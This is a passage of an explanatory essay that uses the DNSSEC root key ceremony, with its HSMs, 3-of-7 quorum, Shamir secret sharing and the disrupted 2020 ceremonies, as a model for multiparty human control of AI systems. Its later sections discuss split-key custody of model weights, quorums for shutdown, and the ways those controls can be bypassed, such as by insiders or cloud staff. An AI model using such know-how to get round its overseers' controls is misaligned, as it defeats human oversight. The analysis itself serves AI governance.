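# DNSSEC root key custody as a model for multiparty control of AI systems

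## How the DNSSEC root key is held and used

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use to reach one another. The DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC) add strong protection against forged answers, which the original design lacked. They let a resolver, the server that looks up names on a user's behalf, check by digital signature that an answer is authentic. Every such check leads back to a single key at the top of the system, the root key, technically called the key-signing key (KSK). ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates the domain name system, keeps the private half of that key offline at two sites in the United States. ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people in four different roles to take part whenever the private key is used, three of them from outside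 ICANN. These sessions, known as key ceremonies, are usually held four times a year and follow a script in front of witnesses and cameras.

Some researchers want a similar arrangement for AI systems, in which several parties must consent before anyone can use a powerful model's weights, start a very large training run or give a shutdown command. Model weights are the numbers learned in training, and whoever has them and enough computing power can run the model. The root key is an attractive precedent because the arrangement has run since 2010, its rules are public, and anyone can watch the recordings. But it guards a rather unusual thing, and how far it can serve as a precedent for AI depends on details that short accounts tend to leave out, starting with what the key signs.

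### Signatures and the chain of trust

A digital signature scheme uses a private key, which must stay secret, to sign data and a public key, which anyone may have, to check the signature. The root key is an RSA key pair. To sign some data, the signer first computes a hash, a 256-bit digest that changes completely if even one character of the data changes. The signer pads the hash into a large number m and computes the signature s = mᵈ mod n, where n is the product of two secret primes and d is the private key. Anyone who knows n and the public exponent e can compute sᵉ mod n and check that the result is m. If it is, somebody with access to d signed exactly these data. The root key's n is 2,048 bits long, and the scheme is safe as long as nobody can factor it.

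A valid signature proves where data came from and that they have not changed since they were signed, but not that they are correct or that signing them was a good idea. ICANN similarly notes that DNSSEC offers no way to tell which legal entity is behind a domain name.

Resolvers check signatures in a chain. Suppose a user wants www.example.org. The resolver starts with a trust anchor, a public key that its software is configured to trust without further proof. In DNSSEC, this is the public half of the root key. The resolver fetches the root zone's set of public keys and checks the root key's signature on that set. The set includes the zone key, which the resolver uses to check everything else in the root zone, a list of top-level domains such as .org and .jp with pointers to their servers. The entry for .org includes a hash of .org's key-signing key. The resolver fetches .org's keys, compares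 the key-signing key with the hash, and repeats the procedure for example.org until it reaches the address the user asked for. If any signature in the chain is bad, a validating resolver rejects the answer.

### What the root key signs, and what Verisign signs

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) restricts the root key to signing the root zone's set of public keys, apart from self-signatures that prove possession of the private key. (IANA, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, is the older name for the functions that ICANN now performs through an affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers.) The zone key, which belongs to a different organisation, the American company Verisign, signs everything else in the root zone. The ceremony therefore does not sign the root zone itself, although simplified accounts often say it does.

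Most domains that use DNSSEC also have two keys, but unlike at the root, one operator normally runs both. Verisign explains in a blog post on its part in the ceremonies that the root key signs only when the keys change, while the zone key signs whenever any other data in the zone change. Verisign's system signs the root zone semi-automatically every day and introduces a new zone key every three months.

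The zone key has serious controls, but a single company, Verisign, runs them. Its practice statement (Verisign, 2024) describes hardware that stays online in locked cabinets, behind several tiers of physical security with biometric checks. People with physical access to the devices do not hold the associated secret shares. Manual signing takes two trusted people, or one trusted person and an automated process. Verisign keeps its detailed security policies confidential and can sign without an outside volunteer present.

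A ceremony delegates the authority to sign the root zone by determining which zone keys are valid and until when. The people at the ceremony do not see or approve changes to the zone itself. When the operator of a top-level domain wants its entry changed, it sends a request to ICANN's affiliate, which validates it. Verisign then makes the change, signs the new zone and distributes it to the twelve organisations that run the root servers. If someone inside Verisign signed a false entry for a country's domain, resolvers would accept it because the signature would be genuine.

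ICANN delegates authority for short periods, dividing each quarter into nine ten-day slots and lengthening the last if the quarter exceeds ninety days. The ceremony produces one signed key set for each slot, valid for 21 days so that consecutive signatures overlap. In the signing file for the last quarter of 2022, which Verisign reproduced in its post, the first signature ran from 1 to 22 October, the second from 11 October to 1 November, and the ninth from 20 December to 10 January. Verisign receives all nine key sets together and publishes each one in its slot. The first and last slots carry both the outgoing and incoming zone keys, so that resolvers never receive a signature from a key they do not already have. One afternoon's ceremony therefore lets a single company operate the root for about three months, after which its authority expires unless another ceremony is held.

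### Who can unlock what

The root key is stored in hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that sign data with a private key without revealing it. An HSM takes in a short piece of data and puts out a signature. The private key leaves it only in encrypted form, for backup, and the HSM can destroy the key if it detects tampering. Some processors have a related feature called an enclave, a protected area that shields code and data from the machine's owner. Enclaves matter for AI because a model's weights have to be in a working processor whenever the model runs, and running a model is a much broader task than producing signatures.

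ICANN has built a series of barriers around the HSMs, and passing each one requires different people. The roles below follow the 2025 practice statement and IANA's more detailed *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022).

| Role | What the person holds | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony Administrator | Entry credentials and a guard key | The safe room, together with an Internal Witness; half of the lock on each deposit box |
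| Internal Witness | Entry credentials | The safe room, together with the Ceremony Administrator |
| Safe Security Controller 1 (two per site, either will do) | Combination of the equipment safe | The HSMs and the encrypted backups |
| Safe Security Controller 2 (two per site, either will do) | Combination of the credentials safe | The deposit boxes inside it, which stay locked |
| Crypto Officer (seven per site, three needed) | Metal key to one deposit box | A smartcard that helps to activate an HSM |
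| Recovery Key Share Holder (seven in all, five needed) | A share of a recovery key, in a bank box or similar store | Together with four others, the protection on the backups |

A ceremony needs at least seven people: one administrator, one witness, two safe controllers and three Crypto Officers. The 2022 procedure adds a second witness and a system administrator, for a total of nine. Filip, a Crypto Officer, counted 14 people at a May 2022 session that lasted six hours and also included other business.

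Only the Crypto Officers and the Recovery Key Share Holders come from outside. ICANN calls them Trusted Community Representatives and chooses them from people in the internet's technical community who have no affiliation with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign. Each Crypto Officer has a metal key that, together with the Ceremony Administrator's guard key, opens a box containing a smartcard in a sealed bag. Three of these cards switch on a device that contains the whole root key. A Crypto Officer therefore holds no part of the root key, contrary to popular descriptions of the representatives as people who each hold a piece of the internet's master key. IANA's published policy sets the PIN on every card to 11223344, so the protection comes from the boxes, the safes and the people present.

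This differs from a threshold signature, in which several parties compute one signature together and the complete private key never exists in one place. Every working HSM for the root holds the complete key, and the threshold is a requirement that three of seven officers take part before the device will operate. That requirement does not protect against a hidden flaw in an HSM. ICANN handles that risk with measures such as independent certification, tamper-evident packaging and serial numbers that staff check on arrival.

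The Recovery Key Share Holders do hold pieces of a secret, though again not of the root key. Their shares belong to a second key that protects the backups, and they come from secret sharing, a way to split a secret so that a set number of shares rebuild it and fewer reveal nothing. The usual construction for five of seven hides the secret S in a polynomial with four random coefficients:

f(x) = S + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴

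Each holder receives one point on the curve: f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(7). Five points determine a curve of this degree, and so they determine f(0), which is S. Four points fit one curve for every possible value of S, and anyone who has only four has learned nothing. (The arithmetic runs modulo a large prime, which makes that exact.)

Five share holders who conspired could not restore the key by themselves, because the encrypted backups are in the equipment safes, and reaching them requires an administrator, a witness and a safe controller. The staff have the backups but cannot decrypt them, so ICANN needs both groups to restore the key if it loses its HSMs. Once a year, ICANN asks each holder to prove that they still have their share.

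Older descriptions of the equipment may be out of date, because ICANN began to change its hardware in 2024. According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, a ceremony that April introduced successor HSMs and generated a new root key. The 2025 policy covers both the old and new devices. The older Keyper devices are backed up onto smartcards under a "storage master key", which is split among the share holders. The newer Thales Luna devices are backed up onto special backup HSMs, and the secret that is split is a "domain key", which permits copying from one device to another. Under the practice statement, five of seven Recovery Key Share Holders or Crypto Officers can rebuild a domain key, but only the share holders can rebuild a storage master key. The main thresholds are still three of seven to activate and five of seven to recover.

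### From sealed HSM to published signature

ICANN held its most recent ceremony on 12 November 2026 in Culpeper, Virginia, to sign the keys for the first quarter of 2027. Ceremonies alternate between Culpeper and El Segundo, California. At the August ceremony in El Segundo, staff also destroyed two retired HSMs, as IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* shows.

A month or two earlier, Verisign prepares a key signing request, a file with the public keys for the coming quarter in nine bundles, and sends it to ICANN over an authenticated connection. Verisign signs each bundle with the zone key active at the time to prove that it holds the matching private key.

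The administrator and a witness enter the ceremony room together, since the access system does not let either of them be there alone. The safe room is a cage that can be entered only from the ceremony room. They escort the two safe controllers in, and each controller opens one safe. An HSM, a laptop and a disc with the laptop's operating system are removed from the equipment safe. The Crypto Officers open their deposit boxes with the administrator and take out their cards. Everything is in numbered tamper-evident bags, and the people present compare the numbers with the records from the previous ceremony. Checking these numbers is a large part of the outside representatives' job. One representative describes the role in *Signing the root in public* (2025), published by APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, as observer and keyholder, with ICANN staff carrying out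 the signing.

The laptop boots from the read-only disc, and the administrator sets its clock by hand. A cable joins the laptop to the HSM, and neither is connected to a network. Three officers' cards go into the HSM one after another, after which it is ready to sign. At least three officers must stay in the room while the HSM is active.

Staff then plug in a USB stick with Verisign's request. The signing program checks the self-signatures and the format and displays, for each of the nine bundles, the start date, the end date and the short tags that identify the zone keys. It also displays a hash of the whole file, as a string of digits and 32 English words. For the last quarter of 2022 the words began "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk dinosaur". A Verisign employee, whose identity and employment the others have just verified, reads out the words for the file that Verisign sent, while everyone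 else follows on the screen. If the two lists match, the file in the laptop is the one Verisign sent. The check would not detect a wrong key that Verisign had put into its own request.

The administrator tells the program to proceed, and the HSM signs. Staff then deactivate the HSM, seal it and the cards in fresh bags, record the bag numbers and lock the safes. A member of ICANN's security team takes away the signed response on a USB stick and usually sends it to Verisign the next day. Verisign verifies the signatures against the public trust anchor before loading them into its system. From 1 January, resolvers worldwide will receive the first of the new key sets.

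The signing takes very little time. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63*, the public archive of the November session, includes log files named with their start times. The ceremony opened at 18:00 UTC, the HSM's log started at 18:51, and the four signing runs started between 19:25 and 19:39. Nearly all the rest of the afternoon was spent getting the key out safely and putting it back. Four runs were needed because ICANN is replacing the root key. One run produced signatures for moving the replacement forward a stage, one for holding it at the current stage, and two for backing out. Verisign can publish whichever set is needed.

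Ceremonies do not always follow the script exactly. A Crypto Officer writing for LACNIC (2025), the address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, called the April 2025 ceremony the first in two years without an exception to the script. The procedure requires staff to document all exceptions, even minor ones, and treat them as incidents.

### The conditions that make this workable

These procedures take a lot of work to produce a few signatures. Six conditions make them practical, and an AI system controlled by several keyholders would need the same conditions or substitutes for them.

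Each signing involves very little data. An RSA signature from a 2,048-bit key is 256 bytes, so the nine signatures in a normal quarter total 2,304 bytes, less than a page of text. A person can carry the request and the response across the room on a USB stick, so the signing equipment doesn't need a network. The list of what the key will sign also fits on one screen, so the witnesses can read all of it.

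The root key is rarely used, by design. If it had to sign every change to the root zone, officers would have to fly to Virginia or California every day. The zone key is used for these changes instead, but this leaves the daily work to one company. Any scheme that puts a slow committee above a fast system will need a similar delegate, and much of the scheme's security will depend on that delegate.

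The schedule leaves time to spare, so nobody ever has to decide within minutes. ICANN must hold each ceremony at least 33 days before the quarter it covers begins, and the November session came 50 days before. ICANN keeps the day after each ceremony free as a reserve. It can also sign further ahead when it has reason to worry, as in April 2020, when one ceremony covered three quarters. If too few officers can travel, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) provides for them to send their keys by courier or, failing that, for staff to drill open the boxes while being filmed.

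The people in the room also know beforehand what a correct result looks like. The dates follow a fixed calendar, the hash must match, and the program checks the form of the request. Keyholders must be attentive and honest, but they do not have to judge whether the contents of the root zone are wise or whether a top-level domain deserves its entry. It is easy for them to consent responsibly because a careful stranger could verify the right answer.

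Outsiders can check both the signing process and the signatures it produces. ICANN streams the ceremonies and afterwards publishes the annotated script, the footage from three cameras, the logs, and the laptop's operating system with its hash. An independent accounting firm also audits the operation every year. Every validating resolver tests the signatures, so a faulty one would soon cause failures. But if someone secretly used the real key to sign a rogue key set and deployed it against a handful of victims, the signature would pass every test a resolver applies. The only protection against such an attack is evidence about the process from the bags, the logs, the cameras and the people who watched.

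Finally, the software that relies on the root key can switch to a new one. The key has power only because resolvers check signatures against it. ICANN has replaced it once, in 2018, and IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives 11 October 2026 as the date for the second replacement. In an emergency, ICANN undertakes to be able to publish an interim trust anchor within 48 hours, although resolvers around the world would need longer to adopt it. Resolvers that had adopted the new anchor and dropped the old one would reject any signature made with a stolen copy of the old key.

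## How many keyholders must agree

Raising m, the number of keyholders who must agree, makes it harder for a few corrupt, coerced or careless keyholders to use the key without the others, but easier for a few who are ill, travelling or forgetful to prevent everyone else from using it. ICANN chose three of seven for routine use of the root key and five of seven for rebuilding the secret that protects its backups. The effect of a threshold also depends partly on what the keyholders' credentials do, and descriptions often confuse three different arrangements.

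### Where the whole key exists

The Crypto Officers' cards only switch on an HSM that already holds the complete signing key, so anyone who could defeat the HSM would not need the cards. With secret sharing, the complete key exists only when someone creates and splits it, and when the holders rebuild it on a machine to use it. Whoever controls that machine can keep a copy and later use the key without the holders' agreement. With a threshold signature, the holders never assemble the key, even to sign.

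| Arrangement | What each keyholder has | Where the complete key exists |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials for one HSM | A card that counts towards switching the device on | Inside the HSM, all the time |
| Secret sharing | A share of the key | Where someone creates it, and wherever m holders rebuild it |
| Threshold signature | A share that computes part of a signature | Nowhere, if the holders also generate the key jointly; otherwise, briefly, on the machine that dealt the shares |

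Real products mix these arrangements. Thales' manual for the root's newer Luna HSMs, *MofN Secret Sharing (quorum or multi-person access control)*, describes splitting the secret that unlocks the device into up to sixteen parts. The officers rebuild the secret inside the HSM, which checks that each part belongs to that secret and that nobody has presented the same part twice. The signing key stays in the device throughout, so this is still the arrangement in the table's first row, with secret sharing used to unlock the device.

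### Shamir's scheme in small numbers

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the polynomial method of secret sharing in 1979. Suppose the secret is the number 11 and any three of seven holders should be able to recover it. All arithmetic is modulo 17, which means that only the remainder after division by 17 counts. The person who deals the shares picks two random coefficients, here 6 and 3, and forms a polynomial whose value at zero is the secret:

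f(x) = 11 + 6x + 3x² (mod 17)

Holder 1's share is 3, the remainder when f(1) = 20 is divided by 17. The seven shares, in order, are 3, 1, 5, 15, 14, 2 and 13.

To recover the secret, three holders multiply their shares by fixed numbers and add the results. The multiplier for holder i is the product of j/(j − i) over the other two participants j. For holders 1, 2 and 3, the multipliers are 3, −3 and 1, so they compute

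3 × 3 − 3 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 11.

Holders 2, 4 and 6 happen to have the same multipliers. They get 3 × 1 − 3 × 15 + 1 × 2 = −40, which is also 11 modulo 17.

Suppose holders 1 and 2 conspire without a third. They know from the first calculation that the secret equals 6 plus holder 3's share. But that share is equally likely to be any of the 17 possible values, so the secret is too. More computing power would not help them, because their two shares contain no information about the secret.

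The basic scheme does not detect lies. If holder 3 hands in 6 instead of 5, the group recovers 12 and cannot tell from the arithmetic that it is wrong. Practical systems add checks for this.

### Signing without assembling the key

Because an RSA signer raises a number to a secret power d, several parties can split the work by splitting d. In a toy example with n = 33, public exponent 3 and d = 7, three parties hold the shares 1, 2 and 4, which add up to 7. To sign h = 2, they separately compute 2¹ = 2, 2² = 4 and 2⁴ = 16. The product of these results is 128, or 29 modulo 33, which is the same signature a single signer with d = 7 would produce. Anyone can check it with the public key by confirming that 29³ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 33. With numbers of realistic size, nobody can work out a party's share from its partial result.

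This version requires all three parties. For an m-of-n rule, the parties hold Shamir shares of d and apply the multipliers from the previous example as exponents. (RSA requires some extra steps, because the modulus for arithmetic on the exponents must stay secret.) The finished signature looks like any other, so existing software would accept it. It does not show which parties took part, so identifying them requires separate records.

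### The odds of misuse and paralysis

Let a be the probability that a given keyholder is absent when needed, and c the probability that an attacker has compromised them. If the keyholders fail independently of one another, both risks follow from the binomial distribution, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n:

P(paralysis) = Σ C(n, k) aᵏ (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from n − m + 1 to n

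P(misuse) = Σ C(n, k) cᵏ (1 − c)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from m to n

A 3-of-7 rule fails for lack of people only if at least five keyholders are absent. With a = 10%, the probability of this is 21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷, or about 0.02%. The table gives results for several rules, with c = 5%. The values of a and c are illustrative, not estimates for any real group.

| Rule | Too few available | Enough compromised |
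|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 27% | 0.0125% |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 0.73% |
| 3-of-7 | 0.02% | 0.38% |
| 4-of-7 | 0.27% | 0.02% |
| 5-of-7 | 2.6% | 0.0006% |

With n fixed, raising m lowers one risk and raises the other. Adding keyholders can reduce both, and 5-of-7 does better than 2-of-3 in each column. Both risks shrink towards zero as the group grows, provided that m/n stays above c and below 1 − a. In practice, the size of the group is limited by how many suitable people an organisation can find and keep. Thales advises setting M to the number of officers who can reasonably be available every time, and N high enough to cover holidays, sickness and business travel. That would explain why ICANN requires three people at a routine quarterly event and five in an emergency.

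A recent example of the top row of the table is the 2025 election of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the cryptographers' professional body. The election ran on Helios, an electronic voting system that encrypts the ballots. Three members of the election committee acted as trustees, each holding part of the key for decrypting the result. As with a threshold signature, each trustee computes a share of the answer and nobody assembles the key. All three had to take part. Two uploaded their shares, but the third had irretrievably lost their private key, so nobody could recover the tally. In its 21 November announcement, IACR (2025) called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The association voided the election, scheduled a new one to run until 20 December, and adopted a 2-of-3 rule with a written procedure for trustees.

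Under the new rule, two trustees can collude to decrypt the result or individual votes without the third. IACR had required all three in order to prevent this. On the table's assumptions, moving from 3-of-3 to 2-of-3 makes paralysis about ten times less likely and misuse about 58 times more likely. That tradeoff is probably reasonable for a society of cryptographers electing its officers.

The case also shows that a lost key is a more serious problem than an absent keyholder, because the loss is permanent. Losses also add up if nobody checks for them. If each of seven holders has a 2% chance per year of losing their share, and nobody replaces lost shares, a 5-of-7 scheme has a 12% chance of being unusable after ten years. The root's annual inventory of recovery shares guards against this. IANA's 2022 procedure also lets ICANN generate a new recovery key and distribute new shares, as long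 as it still has working HSMs and all seven share holders attend. The IACR's trustees had no device that held a complete key.

### When keyholders fail together

All the figures in the table assume that keyholders fail independently. If three of the seven work for the same employer, and whatever compromises one compromises all three, each person's risk is still 5%, but an attacker now has a 5% chance of getting all three at once. That is enough to meet the threshold under a 3-of-7 rule, so the risk of misuse rises from 0.38% to about 5%. Under 5-of-7, it rises from 0.0006% to 0.07%, because the attacker still needs two of the other four. Shared absences also raise the risk of paralysis. If there is a 10% chance that the employer forbids travel and all three stay at home, the chance of paralysis under 5-of-7 rises from 2.6% to 10.3%.

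A threshold therefore has to be based on the number of independent interests, since the number of people can be misleading. IANA's policy requires the root's Crypto Officers to come from separate organisations, but seven people with seven employers may still be subject to the same government's court order or border closure.

A fault in something that all the keyholders rely on is worse, because no choice of m helps. At a root ceremony, everybody follows one script and reads one screen. If there is a probability q that the script or the signing software contains a fault that produces a harmful signature, the formula becomes

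P(misuse) = q + (1 − q) × P(enough keyholders compromised).

With q = 0.1%, the risk is at least 0.1% whether the rule requires three honest people or all seven. Attackers who deceive honest signers about what they are signing exploit the same weakness. Better protection comes from variety, such as a second program written by someone else or a keyholder who checks the request on their own equipment.

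### The two disrupted ceremonies of 2020

For ten years, ICANN solved every problem that arose at a root key ceremony the same day. Then two ceremonies in a row went badly wrong, for different reasons.

A root key signing ceremony was due in El Segundo on 12 February 2020. The day before, staff began replacing the locks on the two safes because the manufacturer had discontinued the old model. One replacement went smoothly, but the other safe, which held HSMs, would not open. Its lock registered the correct combination, but the bolt did not move. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) announced the delay and named the duplicate site in Virginia as a fallback. A locksmith then spent about 20 hours over two days drilling into the safe, which triggered some of its defences. In *Root KSK Management in 2020* (2020), Kim Davies, who runs the IANA functions at ICANN, said that the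 staff could not see inside the safe, had to consider whether the controller had simply misdialled, and worried about setting off more of the defences.

The delay nearly left ICANN without a quorum, though the keyholders had done nothing wrong. These outside representatives had flown in for two days, one for the ceremony and one in reserve. One of them recounts in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020) that only the required three could stay longer. They held the ceremony on the evening of Saturday 15 February, leaving out some optional steps.

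A threshold covers only one of the requirements for a ceremony. Besides three of the seven officers, a ceremony needs one of two controllers for each safe. If each controller also has a 10% chance of being absent, there is about a 2% chance (1 − 0.99²) that at least one safe has no controller. That is roughly a hundred times the chance of having too few officers, and it does not include broken locks. Increasing the number of officers from seven to nine would therefore barely change the chance that the ceremony takes place. ICANN protects against these other failures with duplicate equipment, a second site and permission to force the safes open.

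The pandemic, by contrast, left fewer than the required three officers able to attend a ceremony. The next ceremony, the forty-first, was due on 23 April in Culpeper. Of the seven officers assigned there, three lived in the United States, and only two of those could attend on the date. If each officer independently had a 10% chance of being absent, fewer than three of the seven would be available about once in 5,700 ceremonies, or once in 1,400 years.

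ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) record that the board approved four options, in order of preference, a week before the ceremony. The ceremony could go ahead as planned, or move to a date when all three American officers could come, with no substitute if one fell ill. If neither was possible by 8 May, staff in Los Angeles could hold it without any outside representatives in the room. If that too failed by 19 June, the last resort was to stop signing the root zone and urge resolver operators everywhere to turn off validation. The board expected this to cause widespread outages and thought it might permanently destroy trust in DNSSEC. Doing nothing would have been no better, since validation would have begun to fail in July.

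ICANN took the third option and moved the ceremony to El Segundo. Four officers, one more than the rule required, each sent their credentials to a different staff member in the Los Angeles area. Seven people attended in person, as planned in ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*. The absent officers watched by video link and could interrupt. Staff signed nine months of key sets instead of three. They repeated the reduced format in February 2021 and signed another nine months, as Pavez (2020) had announced in *KSK Ceremony 42 Date and Plan*. The two ceremonies covered the eighteen months from July 2020 to December 2021.

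On both occasions, enough officers' cards went into the HSM to satisfy the 3-of-7 rule in a narrow sense, but the people who carried them all worked for the organisation that the outside officers exist to check. When ICANN circulated the plan in March 2020, Sergey Myasoedov replied on a mailing list for DNS operators that using the credentials without their owners would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. The ICANN board acknowledged the danger and relied on outside auditors, live video and published records to offset it. That seems reasonable given the alternatives, although these measures are better at exposing misuse than preventing it. Davies observed that spreading roles around the world to avoid collusion becomes "basically your worst enemy" in a recovery of this kind.

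### Which AI decisions can be signed early

The root got through both disruptions because nobody needed the signatures yet. When the safe jammed, the first signatures from that ceremony were due for use on 1 April, more than six weeks after the ceremony eventually took place. During the April disruption, 69 days remained before the July deadline, enough to try the options one by one. And because the keyholders knew what the next signatures should look like, they could make extra ones. The IACR had no such margin because its trustees could not decrypt a result before people had voted, and by then the key was gone.

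But signing early weakens control, because keyholders cannot easily withdraw a signature that someone else already has. IANA's policy normally forbids signatures that expire more than 180 days ahead. In an emergency, ICANN may make signatures that expire later, but it must hold them back until they come within that limit. ICANN and Verisign must both agree to the arrangement. For those eighteen months, the outside officers consented in advance, and ICANN's staff decided when to release each batch.

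The same method of signing in advance would suit an AI decision that is predictable and unlikely to change. Renewing permission to run a model that has already passed its tests could qualify, and so could the weekly signatures that some researchers propose for AI chips. But permission lasts only a week so that keyholders can refuse to renew it. If they sign nine months' worth in advance, about 39 signatures, whoever stores the signatures can keep the chips running even if the keyholders later learn of a reason to stop. ICANN could accept that because a properly made zone key rarely becomes unacceptable during the quarter it was made for, whereas a model's users may discover a dangerous ability in it on any day.

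Starting a large training run is closer to the root's situation. Developers plan such runs well in advance, so keyholders could meet weeks before the start date, and if a safe jams, the run starts late. Keyholders can't approve the release of a finished model early, because the evidence they need doesn't exist until testing is complete. They can usually take their time, though, and the harm from a missed quorum is mostly commercial.

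Keyholders cannot know beforehand when they will need an emergency shutdown, and the 10% absence rate used above is far too optimistic when they must respond within minutes. If each of seven keyholders has an even chance of being reachable, a 5-of-7 rule fails 77% of the time, 3-of-7 fails 23% of the time, and 2-of-7 still fails 6% of the time. Letting any one of the seven stop the system reduces the failure rate to below 1%. This makes unnecessary stops more likely, but the keyholders can reverse those without haste, under a separate and higher threshold for restarting. They could also sign a stop order in advance and leave it with the operator, in which case the operator alone decides whether to use it.

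## Putting model weights under shared keys

The root key can sign without leaving its HSM, but a model's weights have to be readable wherever the model runs. Most proposals for shared custody of weights therefore give the keyholders a decryption key instead of a signing key.

### Nine governments and one decryption key

In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed that a group of democracies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. By AGI he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) lists nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes and host half of the data centres. To guard against the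 United States taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists, the project would encrypt the model weights and give a part to each founding member, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the members (six of the nine) agreed.

MacAskill presents the plan as work in progress and includes the split weights only "if technically feasible". A footnote in the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests Shamir's secret sharing or a similar method. The draft treaty printed with it has no clause about keys or split weights, but it defines a secure model as one that could not be stolen even in a state-level cyberattack.

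Engineers would first have to decide what to split. A Shamir share is as large as the secret, so splitting a terabyte of weights directly would give each member a terabyte to store. Encrypting the weights with a 256-bit key and splitting the key would require much less storage, since each share would be about 32 bytes. The members could also encode the encrypted file as nine fragments, each a sixth of its size, so that any six could rebuild it. This would protect the other members from losing the file if the United States erased the copies in its own data centres.

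A plain 6-of-9 split would also conflict with the plan's voting rules. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, need two-thirds of the votes as well as two-thirds of the founding members, so the United States can block any of them. But it could not block a 6-of-9 decryption, because any six of the other eight members could rebuild the key without it. A two-step split would fix this. The dealer picks a random number A, gives it to the United States, and computes

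B = K − A (modulo a large prime),

where K is the key. The dealer then splits B among the other eight members under a 5-of-8 rule. Decryption now takes the United States and five others, which is still six founding members, and neither side can learn anything about K alone. The price is that A becomes a single point of failure, much like the private key that the IACR's trustee lost.

### Approval of each use

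Under MacAskill's plan, the members decide whether someone may decrypt the weights. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology, would have them decide on each use of the model. OpenMined's *Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate*, drawn from comments to a US government agency under the Biden administration, describes a company that loads its model into an enclave and shares control with a national regulator and an ethics committee. The enclave runs a request only if at least two of the three approve.

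The same hardware could enforce very different rules. At one extreme, OpenMined imagines a whole country taking part, with any two people able to approve a use. Such a model would seem open to everyone, because nearly every request would find two people willing to approve it. If each of a million participants had a 0.01% chance of approving a dangerous request, about a hundred would approve it on average, and the rule requires only two. Judging how strict a scheme is therefore requires knowing who can approve a use, as well as how many approvals are needed.

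People cannot vote on millions of requests a day, and OpenMined suggests that automatic review could make decisions seem instantaneous. Stakeholders would then contribute the rules that the software applies, whereas a Crypto Officer watches one signature. OpenMined acknowledged that the complete system did not exist and estimated that it could be ready for production in two to three years with proper investment.

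It also proposed dividing a model's abilities among different groups of keyholders. In retrieval-based systems, a model looks up part of what it needs in a database instead of holding everything in its weights. DeepMind's RETRO, which works this way, performed comparably to OpenAI's GPT-3 at a twenty-fifth of the size. One group could control the biology section of such a database and another the cybersecurity section, and either could close its section without stopping the rest. This would restrict knowledge that the model has to look up, but it would do much less to limit a model whose weights already contain the relevant science or that can work out what is missing.

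### Two employees of one company

AI companies already require more than one person to approve access to model weights. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it listed two-party authorisation for weight access among more than a hundred security controls. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes the rule as a second employee approving each request. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, commits the company to multi-party approval for unreleased weights and to encryption "at rest and in transit". This covers weights stored on disk or sent over a network, but not weights in use while a model is running.

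Requiring a second person to approve access to model weights protects the company against a single employee or stolen password. It doesn't protect against the company itself, since both people work for it and its managers can change the rule. Even the protection against employees is limited. Anthropic places "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of its current safeguards and defines them as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. Those must include most of the people whose requests a second employee would approve. The rule is probably most useful against an outsider who has taken over one account.

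Outsiders cannot easily judge how well Anthropic's two-party approval rule works. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's second risk report, the rule is still one of ten listed controls, but Anthropic has redacted caveats on six of them without indicating which six. ICANN, by contrast, publishes even the PIN for its officers' cards. Anthropic has good reasons for secrecy, because its weights are stored on networked machines that people attack every day, but an outside government could not rely on the rule without inspecting it.

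The usual scale for weight security, published in 2024 by the American research institute RAND, runs from level 1, enough to stop amateurs, to level 5, enough to stop the most capable states' top-priority operations. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ties the security of weights to how dangerous a model's abilities are. A newsletter's review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, explains that the April version introduced a "Security Level 2+", which supplements RAND's level 2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. DeepMind can accept a lower level if it judges that adequate, for instance because competitors protect similar models no better.

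Anthropic's policy recommends something more ambitious for the industry as a whole. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, it calls for protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive and refers to RAND's level 4. Two employees can hardly provide that, because a chief executive can give orders to both. An outside keyholder could, but companies have been reluctant to give outsiders a veto. In the security document for OpenAI for Countries, its programme for working with national governments, OpenAI rules out access to its models by any person or entity without its direct approval.

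Governments may become involved anyway. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND's finding that companies may need government help to stop determined states from stealing weights. The report considers a project run by the US government, in which Congress would empower an expert board to approve or reject new training and wider permissions for AI systems. Because the board would have legal authority but no key, its power would depend on the government obeying the law. MacAskill's split key is meant for a government that has stopped doing so.

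A quorum of approvers protects model weights only if nobody can bypass it through the machines that hold them, and several organisations have physical access to those machines without having a vote. Anthropic served Claude Opus 4.6 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as directly. A forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that corporate spies at those companies could probably steal the weights they host. The post describes what cloud staff could do and does not report an actual theft. Anthropic's own report lists corporate espionage among the threats its programme is designed to stop.

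### From the disk into memory

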